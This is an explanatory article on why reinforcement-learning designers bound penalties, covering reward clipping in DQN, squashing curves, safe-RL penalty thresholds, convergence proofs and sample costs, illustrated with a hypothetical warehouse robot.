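# Why reward designers bound penalties: instability, over-caution and paralysis from very large negative rewards

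## What does it mean to bound a penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to an outcome. A penalty is a negative reward for an unwanted outcome, and its size, L, is a positive number, so a penalty of size 10 is a reward of −10. Designers often bound penalties by limiting how large L can get, even for outcomes they consider far worse than the limit implies. Their usual reasons are that very large penalties destabilize learning and make agents too cautious to be useful. The obvious objection is that an agent trained on bounded penalties cannot learn that one accident is a thousand times worse than another.

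### How an agent learns from rewards

An agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, meaning the situation so far as it matters for what comes next (for a robot, say, where it is and what stands around it). It takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. Training is a search for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1:

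$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) gives an example with this discount factor in which rewards of 1, 4, 11, −4 and −10 over five steps give a return of 2.254. The paper also notes that if every reward is between −1 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) in magnitude, which is 100 here. Limiting rewards therefore also limits the returns the agent has to predict, which explains much of the appeal of bounding. The limit on returns is looser, since small penalties can recur and add up.

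The agent has to predict returns because it cannot see them in advance. Its value estimate, Q(s, a), is its learned prediction of the return from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, corrects that estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best that can follow. The bracketed term is the error, the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of it the update corrects. If the step ends the episode (one run of the task), the target is just r, because nothing follows.

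Suppose an action's estimated value is 0, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the action ends the episode with a penalty of 10. The error is −10, so the estimate moves to −1. A penalty of 10,000 would have moved it to −1,000, because the correction here is proportional to the penalty.

In a table with one entry per state and action, that correction changes one entry. Large problems need a neural network, whose weights are shared by all states, so a correction made for one state shifts the estimates for others. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network by reducing the squared error, which makes the weights change in proportion to the error.

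### Four ways of keeping penalties small

People say "bounded rewards" of several different practices, and the arguments for one don't always carry over to the next.

The simplest way to bound a penalty is to choose a modest number in the first place. Unity's *Learning Environment Design Agents*, a guide to training agents inside the company's game engine, includes a small grid world in which the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a pit. In another example, the agent gets 0.1 for each step it keeps a ball balanced on a platform and −1 when the ball drops. The designer chose these small penalties directly, without a rule that truncates larger ones, so the reward may never have reflected severity, meaning how bad the outcome is by the designer's own standard.

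Capping a penalty that varies in size means setting a maximum and recording anything worse as that maximum. In Gymnasium, a library of training environments, the simulated two-legged robot *Humanoid* receives 5 for every step it stays healthy (by default, with its torso at an acceptable height), plus an uncapped reward for moving forward. It also receives a penalty that grows with the square of the external contact forces on its body. This contact penalty is capped at 10.0 by default, so harder knocks increase it only until it reaches that limit. The printed formula applies the cap before multiplying by 0.0000005, which would leave the penalty with almost no effect, but the parameter list describes a cap on the penalty itself, which seems the likelier intention.

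Clipping replaces every reward outside a fixed interval with the nearest end of that interval. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* include a ready-made tool for this, which takes a lower bound, an upper bound or both. A lower bound alone caps only penalties, while adding an upper bound also shrinks large positive rewards. The Atari tools in *Atari Wrappers*, from the popular collection of learning algorithms Stable-Baselines3, use a cruder rule by default and keep only the sign, so that every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. This gives the same result as clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 for whole-number game scores, but not for fractional rewards. For example, one of Unity's examples penalizes the agent by 0.005 per step to hurry it along and by 1 for falling off the playing surface, and the sign rule would turn both penalties into −1.

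Squashing passes rewards or values through a curve that compresses large magnitudes but keeps their order. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, introduced the version that later Atari agents took up, with the curve

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + \epsilon x$$

where ε is a small positive number. The network learns h of the value in place of the value. At each update the algorithm undoes the squashing on the next estimate, discounts it, adds the reward at full size, and squashes the sum to get the new target. A second curve, symlog, uses a logarithm in place of the root: sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents the agent Dreamer, applies it to predictions of rewards and returns. Near zero the curve is almost a straight line, so small rewards pass through nearly unchanged, and the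 inverse curve turns the network's output back into ordinary units. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) adopts the same device for its reward predictor and its value function, on the ground that it keeps reward prediction stable across scales without tuning for each domain.

Squashing does not strictly set a bound, since neither curve ever levels off, but it belongs with the other three because designers use it to solve the same problem. Rescaling, by contrast, keeps penalties in the same proportion to one another. Gymnasium also has a wrapper that divides rewards by the running standard deviation of the discounted return. When all rewards are divided by the same number, a penalty a thousand times larger than another stays a thousand times larger, and the result has no fixed limit.

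### The Atari precedent

The best-known case of clipping comes from DQN (deep Q-network), the agent that Mnih and colleagues built to play Atari 2600 video games from screen pixels. They wanted one design with the same settings to learn every game they tried. This was difficult because some games award single points and others award hundreds or thousands, so a learning rate that suits the first kind produces enormous corrections in the second.

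During training, Mnih and colleagues set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1, and left zeros unchanged. They measured the finished agent on the real scores. They clipped rewards because doing so "limits the scale of the error derivatives" (the quantities used to adjust the weights) and makes it easier to use the same learning rate across games. They acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance because the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". DQN still beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The better-known 2015 version of DQN kept reward clipping and also clipped the errors in the update to between −1 and 1.

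In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) examine this drawback of clipping. They note that clipping changes nothing in Pong, where the rewards already lie between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN records it as 1. An agent trained this way maximises how often it scores, not how much. In the five-step case above, clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 turns the rewards 1, 4, 11, −4 and −10 into 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1. The return falls from 2.254 to 1.039, which is close to a plain count of gains minus losses. Van Hasselt and colleagues accept that counting is a good heuristic in Atari but deny that it generalises to other domains. They also object that clipping changes the objective, sometimes enough to produce a qualitatively different policy. Dann and Thangarajah give the example of Bowling, where clipping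 gives a strike the same reward as knocking down one pin.

DQN's clipping is a limited precedent for bounding penalties. It was an engineering convenience for running many games on one configuration, and its critics' examples all involve large *positive* scores. Neither side was deciding how to penalize a catastrophe. A designer with a single task and a single reward scale could pick a learning rate to suit that task, so one of the two original reasons for clipping would no longer apply. The other reason, limiting the size of the corrections, would still apply wherever ordinary rewards and enormous penalties occur in the same task.

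### A warehouse robot

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for waiting. On the way, it may damage a parcel, which the designer rates at severity 10, or injure a worker, which the designer rates at 10,000. On this scale, one injury is as bad as 1,000 damaged parcels or 10,000 lost deliveries.

Each practice changes these numbers differently. The two squashing rows leave out the small ε term and show the output the network would learn for that reward alone.

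| Treatment | Delivery | Damaged parcel | Injured worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity as rated | 1 | −10 | −10,000 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 for any accident | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cap of 10 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Squashing, square-root curve | 0.41 | −2.32 | −99.0 |
| Squashing, symlog | 0.69 | −2.40 | −9.21 |

A cap of 10 leaves the penalty for the damaged parcel unchanged, because a cap changes only penalties larger than its limit. It cuts the penalty for the injury to a thousandth of its original size, so both accidents receive the same penalty. Clipping distorts the penalties more, since a single delivery then offsets either accident. The fixed penalty gives the same row as clipping only because a delivery is worth exactly 1. If a rush order were worth 5, clipping would cut it to 1, while the fixed penalty and the cap would leave it at 5.

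After squashing, the injury is still worse than the broken parcel, by a factor of about 43 on one curve and a little under 4 on the other, but the agent isn't supposed to act on those factors. The inverse curve turns −9.21 back into −10,000. A designer who used the second curve's squashed numbers as rewards without inverting them would train the robot to treat an injury as roughly four broken parcels.

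### The case for a cap, as claims

Supporters of bounded penalties can draw on five separate arguments for recording an injury to a worker as a reward of −10. People often conflate these arguments, so it helps to state each as a claim that could turn out false.

1. **Beyond some size, a larger penalty changes nothing.** Once L is big enough to make avoiding the outcome the best policy, any further increase is surplus, and a cap above that point costs nothing.

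2. **The theory requires it.** Proofs that algorithms such as Q-learning converge on the right values assume bounded rewards, so a designer who drops the bound gives up the guarantee.

3. **Large penalties destabilise learning.** This was part of the reasoning behind DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues add a mechanism, that a large update may "bump" a deep network's parameters into a region of high error. Unity turns the worry into a rule of thumb: the reward between one decision and the next should stay between −1 and 1, because values outside that range can make training unstable. The guide offers no measurements for the rule.

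4. **Large penalties make inaction the best policy.** If every useful action carries some small chance of a huge penalty, an agent that maximises expected return may do best by waiting forever. Over-caution is giving up more task performance to avoid harm than the designer would want, and paralysis is its extreme, in which the agent does nothing or refuses every task.

5. **Large penalties stop agents from learning to act, even where acting would score better.** Unity warns that excessive negative rewards can leave an agent "failing to learn any meaningful behavior". In *Agent should find a position to move towards, but isn't improving*, a thread on Unity's developer forum, the posted code gives 0.1 for a good estimate of a ball's position and −10 for a bad one. The reply suggests keeping rewards between −1 and 1, and supposes that an idle agent probably sees a negative reward behind every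 action. That is one developer's guess, offered as a guess, and it doesn't separate this claim from the one before it: an agent facing those numbers might be failing to learn, or might have learned correctly that trying doesn't pay.

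## How large must a penalty be to make avoidance optimal?

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut that gains it three extra deliveries, each worth a reward of 1, but is certain to injure a worker. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 2 doesn't deter the robot, because it still comes out 1 ahead. A penalty of 4 makes the longer route optimal, and a penalty of 10,000 leads to exactly the same policy. In this example, any cap on the penalty must be above 3, because a robot whose penalty is capped at 2 will still take the shortcut and injure the worker.

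Real tasks have many states, long delays between mistakes and the accidents they cause, and a lot of randomness, all of which affect the minimum penalty needed to make avoidance optimal.

### A threshold exists when nothing is left to chance

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this for deterministic systems, where each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. The designer marks certain states as failures, and the agent receives the penalty once, on entering one of them. Some other states aren't failures themselves but make failure unavoidable, such as when a robot has driven off a shelf but hasn't yet hit the ground. The states from which the agent can avoid failure forever make up what control theorists call the viability kernel.

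Massiani and colleagues show that, for every penalty above some finite threshold, the policy with the highest penalized return is also the best of the policies that never fail. A policy that stays inside the kernel never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on the penalty's size. But a policy that leaves the kernel must incur the penalty within a limited time (the proof assumes such a limit), so its return falls as the penalty grows. Once the penalty is large enough, leaving is worse than staying from every state in the kernel.

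For an agent that acts in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

$$L^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\text{min}}\right]$$

Here T is the longest a doomed agent can take to fail, and R_doomed is the highest reward per step it can collect before failing. R_out is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the kernel, R_in is the lowest reward for any action that leads into it or keeps the agent there, and V_min is the lowest return from any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. The bracket is roughly the most an agent could gain by giving up safety. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives late.

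The formula does not account for how bad the failure is. A broken parcel and an injured worker have the same threshold if the mistakes that cause them offer the agent the same reward and the failures follow equally soon. Changing the task reward can change the threshold, as Massiani and colleagues show with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they gave a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. They then gave 1 whenever the satellite was near the target altitude, whatever its speed. The required penalty rose to 111 because the satellite could now earn this reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. A different reward, which subtracted points for moving fast and for using the thruster, raised it to 136.

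A designer who followed Unity's advice to keep rewards between −1 and 1 would have set a penalty of at most 1 in the second of these tasks, about a hundredth of what it needed. Every term in the bracket is a reward or a sum of rewards, so dividing all the task rewards by 111 lowers the threshold to 1. The threshold is therefore a ratio between the penalty and the task reward, and a small penalty can meet it only if the task rewards are much smaller still.

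### Delay pushes the floor up

The effect of delay is easiest to see in a simpler bound from Thomas, Luo and Ma's *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). They give the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is going too fast to stop in time. They assume that a failure always follows within H steps of the action that made it inevitable. After a failure, the agent stays in the failed state forever and receives −C at every step.

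Take the most tempting unsafe action possible. The agent earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then pays C at every step after that, so its return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest task reward, r_min, at every step, which gives a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Safety wins for certain if the unsafe return is below this figure. Setting up that inequality, multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

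$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Because the agent receives C at every later step, C is equivalent to a one-time penalty of C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times larger than C at a discount factor of 0.99. With task rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is as follows.

| Steps from mistake to failure (H) | C, paid at every later step | Equivalent one-time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
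| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The same bound also gives the longest delay between mistake and accident at which a given cap still guarantees avoidance. A one-time penalty capped at 10 guarantees avoidance only if the accident comes within 9 steps of the mistake, and a cap of 100 extends this to 68 steps. A cap of 1 falls just short of guaranteeing it for a delay of even one step. These figures are for the worst case, in which the reckless agent earns the top reward on every step until the accident and the careful agent never earns anything. If careful behaviour also earns reward, a smaller penalty is enough, and the threshold of Massiani and colleagues accounts for this through V_min.

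The huge numbers at the bottom of the table come from discounting, so an obvious remedy is to make the agent more patient. At a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 1,000 steps needs a C of only about 1.7, or a one-time penalty of about 1,700. But more patience doesn't always lower the threshold. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot that loses reward while it travels along a shelf and gains reward while it falls off. With their settings, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five. Making a very short-sighted robot more patient lowers the threshold at first, but beyond a certain point raises it again, because the robot gives more weight to the reward it loses along the shelf. As a more dependable fix, they suggest penalizing the earliest bad event in the chain, which for this robot is crossing the ledge rather than hitting the ground.

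Thomas and colleagues used their bound in an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and predicts a few steps ahead. They tested it on four simulated robots that fail by falling over or, in one case, by touching the ground with the head. The algorithm recalculated C during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. They report returns comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer safety violations. They used H = 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, so the penalties were modest compared with others in the table. This makes sense because these robots fall soon after losing their balance.

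The guarantee doesn't fully carry over to these experiments. Thomas and colleagues didn't know the true delay, and chose 10 steps because it worked slightly better than 5. Their proof for learned models also requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under its model, but they averaged over the model's predictions, probably because planning for the worst was too conservative and hampered exploration.

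### Chance makes the floor depend on how much the agent can control

Both results assume that an action either certainly leads to failure or certainly doesn't. Massiani and colleagues expect theirs to extend to noisy systems as long as the agent can stay safe under any noise. If it can't, they expect penalties to start reducing task performance.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) address the noisy case in *ROSARL*. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, even if that probability is still above zero. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards are. They bound it using two properties of the environment, diameter and controllability. The diameter is roughly the longest expected time a policy can take to finish the task. Controllability is the smallest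 nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending.

A short argument shows why these two properties matter. Write D for the diameter and c for controllability, suppose the task rewards run from r_min (zero or below) to r_max (zero or above), and ignore discounting. Switching from a safer policy to a riskier one can gain at most (r_max − r_min)D in task reward. It raises the probability of paying the penalty by at least c, which costs at least cL. The riskier policy therefore loses whenever

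$$L > \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D}{c}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, an expected length of at most 50 steps and a controllability of 0.02, any penalty above 2,500 is enough. If the agent's choices shift the risk by only 0.001, the threshold rises to 50,000. The threshold is highest where the agent has least influence over the accident, so a modest cap on penalties may be too low in a noisy environment.

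Every penalty larger than the Minmax penalty produces safe policies, but a smaller one can too. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for a safe ending and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a safe ending, so the optimal policy is already the safest one and needs no penalty. The Minmax penalty is set by the worst task reward that a designer could combine with a given environment, and a particular task may need far less. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim only that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

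In practice they estimate a penalty from the agent's own value estimates. In a grid world with lava and random slips, an agent trained this way took either a short route or a longer, safer detour, depending on how likely it was to slip. Later, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduced the method to one rule, which sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values estimated so far. This gives the penalty roughly the right scale, because it is based on whole returns rather than single rewards. But the rule doesn't divide by controllability, and in the example above that division made the required penalty 50 times larger. The experiments in simulated control tasks are evidence that the rule often works, but the argument above doesn't guarantee that it will.

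The argument also requires every policy to finish eventually, because otherwise the diameter is infinite. This excludes standing still forever, which would be the safest policy in many open-ended tasks. A designer therefore can't use the bound to check whether a penalty large enough to ensure safety would also make idling optimal.

### Setting a limit on the probability of harm

Often a designer would accept any risk below, say, 1%, rather than insist on the lowest possible risk. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for this case that accounts for chance. The agent keeps a running total of the harm it has caused during an episode and receives a penalty if the total exceeds a limit.

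Their proof rests on a simple comparison. Call the best return that ignores the limit G_free, and the best return that never breaks it G_safe. The policy that never breaks the limit pays no penalty, so the best penalized policy must score at least G_safe. Before penalties it can earn no more than G_free. Its expected penalties therefore come to at most G_free − G_safe. If every episode that breaks the limit costs at least L, keeping the probability of breaking it to α or less requires only

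$$L \ge \frac{G_{\text{free}}-G_{\text{safe}}}{\alpha}$$

If caution lowers the best return from 100 to 80, a 1% limit on the risk requires a penalty of 2,000, and a 0.01% limit requires 200,000. Severity played no part in the deterministic threshold, but it affects the penalty indirectly here, because a designer who thinks an injury is worse than a broken parcel will presumably want it to be rarer, and the required penalty rises in proportion. In this example, a penalty capped at 10 would guarantee nothing, since the formula would limit the risk only to 200%.

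Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem of delay by dividing each penalty by γ^t, where t is the step at which the agent incurs it. This cancels the discounting, so late harm counts as much as early harm. But the penalties in the reward can still be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at step 1,000 is about 23,000 times its basic size.

The bound assumes that some policy never breaks the limit. It guarantees only that the risk stays under α, so the policy may be much more careful than the designer asked for. To address this, Jiang and colleagues start training with a heavy penalty and cut its weight by 5%, down to a set minimum, whenever the agent has stayed within the limit for the last few episodes.

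No penalty would reliably make the agent take exactly the risk it is allowed. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can either stay where it is and receive no reward, or leave, collect a reward of 1 and then fail. They use a discount factor of 0.1 and suppose the designer allows the agent to leave 10% of the time. The best policy is to always leave if the penalty is below 10 and to never leave if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of staying and leaving scores the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose the permitted mixture over any other.

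### The optimal policy is not the one the agent learns

All these thresholds describe the best policy, which an agent in training may find slowly or never. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite threshold exists for a neural network, because a network's estimates for safe states are not independent of its estimates for doomed ones. They also note that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

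Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw part of this trade-off when they varied the penalty in a small test environment, a chain of states. Penalties that were too small could leave the optimal policy unsafe, while penalties that were too large could make learning take longer. A larger penalty can therefore slow learning even when it doesn't change the optimal policy.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report figures for a more realistic task in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so following the path closely meant violating a constraint. In the runs below, the drone received a fixed penalty for every step on which it violated a constraint. The last column shows results from tests with a safety filter, a separate program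 that corrects unsafe actions.

| Penalty per violating step | Training steps with a violation | Return in filtered tests (maximum 250) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% ± 6.6 | 200.2 ± 17.1 |
| 0.01 | 78.0% ± 5.4 | 208.3 ± 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 67.0% ± 4.2 | 210.3 ± 14.4 |
| 1 | 74.5% ± 9.9 | 199.1 ± 15.6 |

Violations were fewest with a penalty of 0.1, and training didn't converge with penalties above 1. Judging by the rewards alone, a penalty of 1 should have deterred violations more than 0.1, because a violating step on which the drone tracks the path perfectly earns nothing at 1 but still earns 0.9 at 0.1.

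The rise from 67.0% to 74.5% is weak evidence. Each figure comes from five training runs, and the spreads overlap. The figures also describe the drone's behaviour during training. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the finished policies with the filter switched off, violations fell as the penalty rose, as the theory would predict. The failure to converge above 1 is the stronger warning, because it leaves no finished policy to test.

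A penalty of 1 can also work for drones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested it in a second experiment, with simpler controls and a simulator modelled on a real drone. Compared with no penalty, it cut violations in training from 47.7% of steps to 14.3% and raised the return on the real drone, again with the filter on, from 263.5 to 311.7 out of a possible 375.

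## Do convergence proofs need bounded rewards?

Some theorems guarantee convergence only for bounded rewards, meaning that there is a finite number R that no reward exceeds in size. R can be as large as the designer likes, so penalties of 2 and 10,000 are both bounded. The boundedness condition therefore doesn't explain why the drone in the last experiment stopped converging once its penalty went above 1.

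### The standard argument

The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that already knows every reward and transition probability and only has to compute the values. If every reward is between −R and R, every return is between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), which is R times the earlier limit for rewards between −1 and 1. For the warehouse robot, whose discount factor is 0.99, all values are within 1,000 of zero with a cap of 10, and within a million with the full penalty of 10,000.

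The agent starts with any set of value estimates and replaces all of them at once, using the Bellman update:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The update is the Q-learning target from earlier, averaged over the possible next states.

Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d for any state and action. Their best values in each next state then also differ by at most d, and averaging over next states can't widen that gap. Multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γd. The reward r(s, a) is the same in both updates, so it cancels when we subtract them. After one update, the two sets are therefore at most γd apart, whatever the rewards are. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gap of 1,000 becomes at most 990.

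An update that always shrinks gaps in this way is called a contraction. David Blackwell proved in 1965 that the Bellman update is a contraction, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the update leaves exactly one bounded set of values unchanged, and those are the optimal values. After k updates, the remaining error is at most γᵏ times the initial error.

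The bound R is needed just to ensure that the largest gap starts out finite, because an infinite gap multiplied by 0.99 is still infinite. The rate at which the gap shrinks depends only on γ. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed reward for each, R always exists, since any finite list of finite numbers has a largest member.

### Learning from experience

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities sees one outcome at a time, so its updates are noisy. A convergence proof also has to show that this noise averages out.

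Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first full proof that Q-learning converges. They assume that every reward is at most some constant R in size, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, such as 1/n on the nth try. They picture each experience as a card in a deck. Replaying the deck from the top down gives an artificial decision problem whose optimal values are exactly the agent's current estimates, and they show that it comes to resemble the real problem as the deck grows.

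R enters their proof in two places. First, they ignore everything after the first s steps, which changes a value by at most γˢR/(1 − γ), and they choose s large enough to make this negligible. Second, the replay may reach the oldest, least reliable cards within those s steps. The resulting error is at most 2sR/(1 − γ), so they wait until the deck is deep enough to make reaching those cards very unlikely. They choose s and the deck's depth for a given R, so a larger R means more steps and a deeper deck, but the proof works for any finite R.

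Two proofs from the next couple of years don't require bounded rewards. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) treats Q-learning as a noisy version of the Bellman update and requires only that the rewards have bounded variance. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, notes that Watkins and Dayan assumed bounded costs, and explicitly allows unbounded costs with finite variance. If the penalty for a damaged parcel is a repair bill that follows a bell curve, no bound R exists because a bell curve has no largest value, but both proofs still apply because its variance is finite.

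Textbooks still differ on whether to assume bounded rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the convergence theorem for "uniformly bounded" rewards, while *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves it for noise with a bounded second moment, meaning that the average squared noise is bounded. Someone who read only the first version could easily and mistakenly conclude that rewards must be bounded.

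The theorem also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. This condition is harder to satisfy, because the warehouse robot would have to keep taking the shortcut that injures workers. The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so they don't cover neural networks, where large penalties may cause trouble for other reasons.

Convergence proofs that assume bounded rewards therefore don't justify a small cap. A penalty of −10,000 for an injury meets the boundedness condition just as a penalty of −10 does. The proofs exclude only penalties that are infinite or have no upper limit, such as a crash penalty that grows with the square of the speed in a simulator with no top speed.

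### What a larger penalty costs in computation and data

A guarantee of eventual convergence doesn't specify how long convergence takes. R does affect that time, by an amount that depends on whether the agent knows the probabilities.

If it does, it can start every estimate at 0, so the initial error is at most R/(1 − γ). To bring the error down to ε, the agent needs a number of updates k of at least

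$$k = \frac{\ln\!\big(R/((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon)\big)}{-\ln \gamma}$$

The number of updates depends on the logarithm of R, so multiplying R by 1,000 adds a fixed number of updates, about 690 at a discount factor of 0.99. The third column below gives the total number of updates for an error of 1, the value of one delivered parcel.

| Largest reward size R | Largest possible value | Updates needed, known model | Samples needed in the worst case, relative to R = 10 |
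|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 688 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,146 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,375 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is for an agent that has to learn from samples. The average of n independent samples has a typical error proportional to their spread divided by √n, so if the spread grows a thousandfold, n has to grow a millionfold to keep the same accuracy. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) collects worst-case bounds for several algorithms, including ordinary Q-learning, and every bound contains the factor R²/ε². Some bounds depend more strongly on the discount factor than others, and the best grow with 1/(1 − γ)³.

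No algorithm can remove the square in the worst case. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Azar and colleagues with proving in 2013 that some problems require that many samples, up to logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, find gaps in that proof but give their own, with the same dependence on ε, for agents that fix in advance how often to sample each action. They use rewards between 0 and 1. Widening the range to R while keeping the same ε is equivalent to requiring an accuracy of ε/R on their scale, so the number of samples needed still grows as R².

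A factor of a million looks like a strong argument for a cap, but there are two reasons to discount it.

Bounds on the number of samples needed are too pessimistic to plan with at any penalty size. Zurek and Chen give an explicit number that is always enough. For a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, their bound is about 16 billion samples of every action in every state, for an error of 1 on a scale that runs to 100. Nobody trains on that basis, so a designer who ignores the bound when rewards are small can't consistently use it as an argument against large ones.

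The comparison also holds ε fixed. Zurek and Chen assume that the agent already knows the rewards, so all of its samples go into learning how likely each outcome is. If an injury counts as 10,000 lost deliveries, then knowing a route's value to within one delivery requires knowing its injury risk to within 1 in 10,000. If an injury counts as 10, knowing the risk to within 1 in 10 is enough. The agent with the cap needs less data because it doesn't have to estimate the risk as precisely. If the designer had multiplied *all* the rewards by 1,000 and accepted an error 1,000 times larger, the number of samples wouldn't have changed.

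### When the variance is small

The worst case also assumes outcomes that vary about as much as R allows. A penalty of L that occurs with probability p has a variance of L²p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and can be far smaller for rare accidents. If the accident is certain, the variance is zero, so a robot whose shortcut always injures a worker needs to observe the outcome only once, whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000.

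If a worse accident is also rarer, the variance grows more slowly than the square of the penalty. A penalty of 10 with probability 0.1 and a penalty of 10,000 with probability 0.0001 both lower the robot's average reward by 1. Their variances are 9 and 9,999, so the second needs about 1,100 times as much data to estimate its average equally precisely, rather than a million times.

Researchers have built this into their guarantees. They often measure learning by regret, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with always following the best policy. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm by Zanette and Brunskill whose regret over K episodes is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

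$$\sqrt{H\,\mathbb{Q}^{*}\,S A K} + H^{5/2} S^2 A$$

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, and ℚ* is the largest variance that any single step can produce. In a deterministic world ℚ* is zero, so the part that grows with K disappears. According to the same paper, when the total reward per episode is at most 1, the best achievable regret is roughly SA in a deterministic world and √(SAK) in the worst noisy one. With 400 state-action pairs and a million episodes (K), these are 400 and 20,000, ignoring constants.

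These bounds still depend on the penalty's size. Regret is measured in units of reward, so with rewards of size up to R, the second term grows in proportion to R, however small the variance. That makes sense, because an agent can't learn about an accident it has never seen. If the accident happens once in 10,000 tries, the robot needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, whether or not the penalty is capped.

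### An infinite penalty

Some designers might want to treat an injury as infinitely bad, so that no number of deliveries can outweigh it. The boundedness assumption rules this out.

Suppose one route injures a worker on one trip in ten and another on one trip in a billion. If the penalty for an injury is 10,000, the expected penalties per trip are 1,000 and 0.00001. Both become infinite if the penalty is infinite, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability or discount factor is still infinity. If every policy carries some risk, including waiting, where someone might trip over the parked robot, then every policy has a return of minus infinity and the agent has no reason to prefer the safer one.

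A reward of minus infinity also breaks learning. Once an estimate reaches minus infinity, averaging it with finite rewards leaves it there, so a single freak accident permanently rules out an action. The contraction argument fails at its first step because the difference between two infinite estimates isn't defined.

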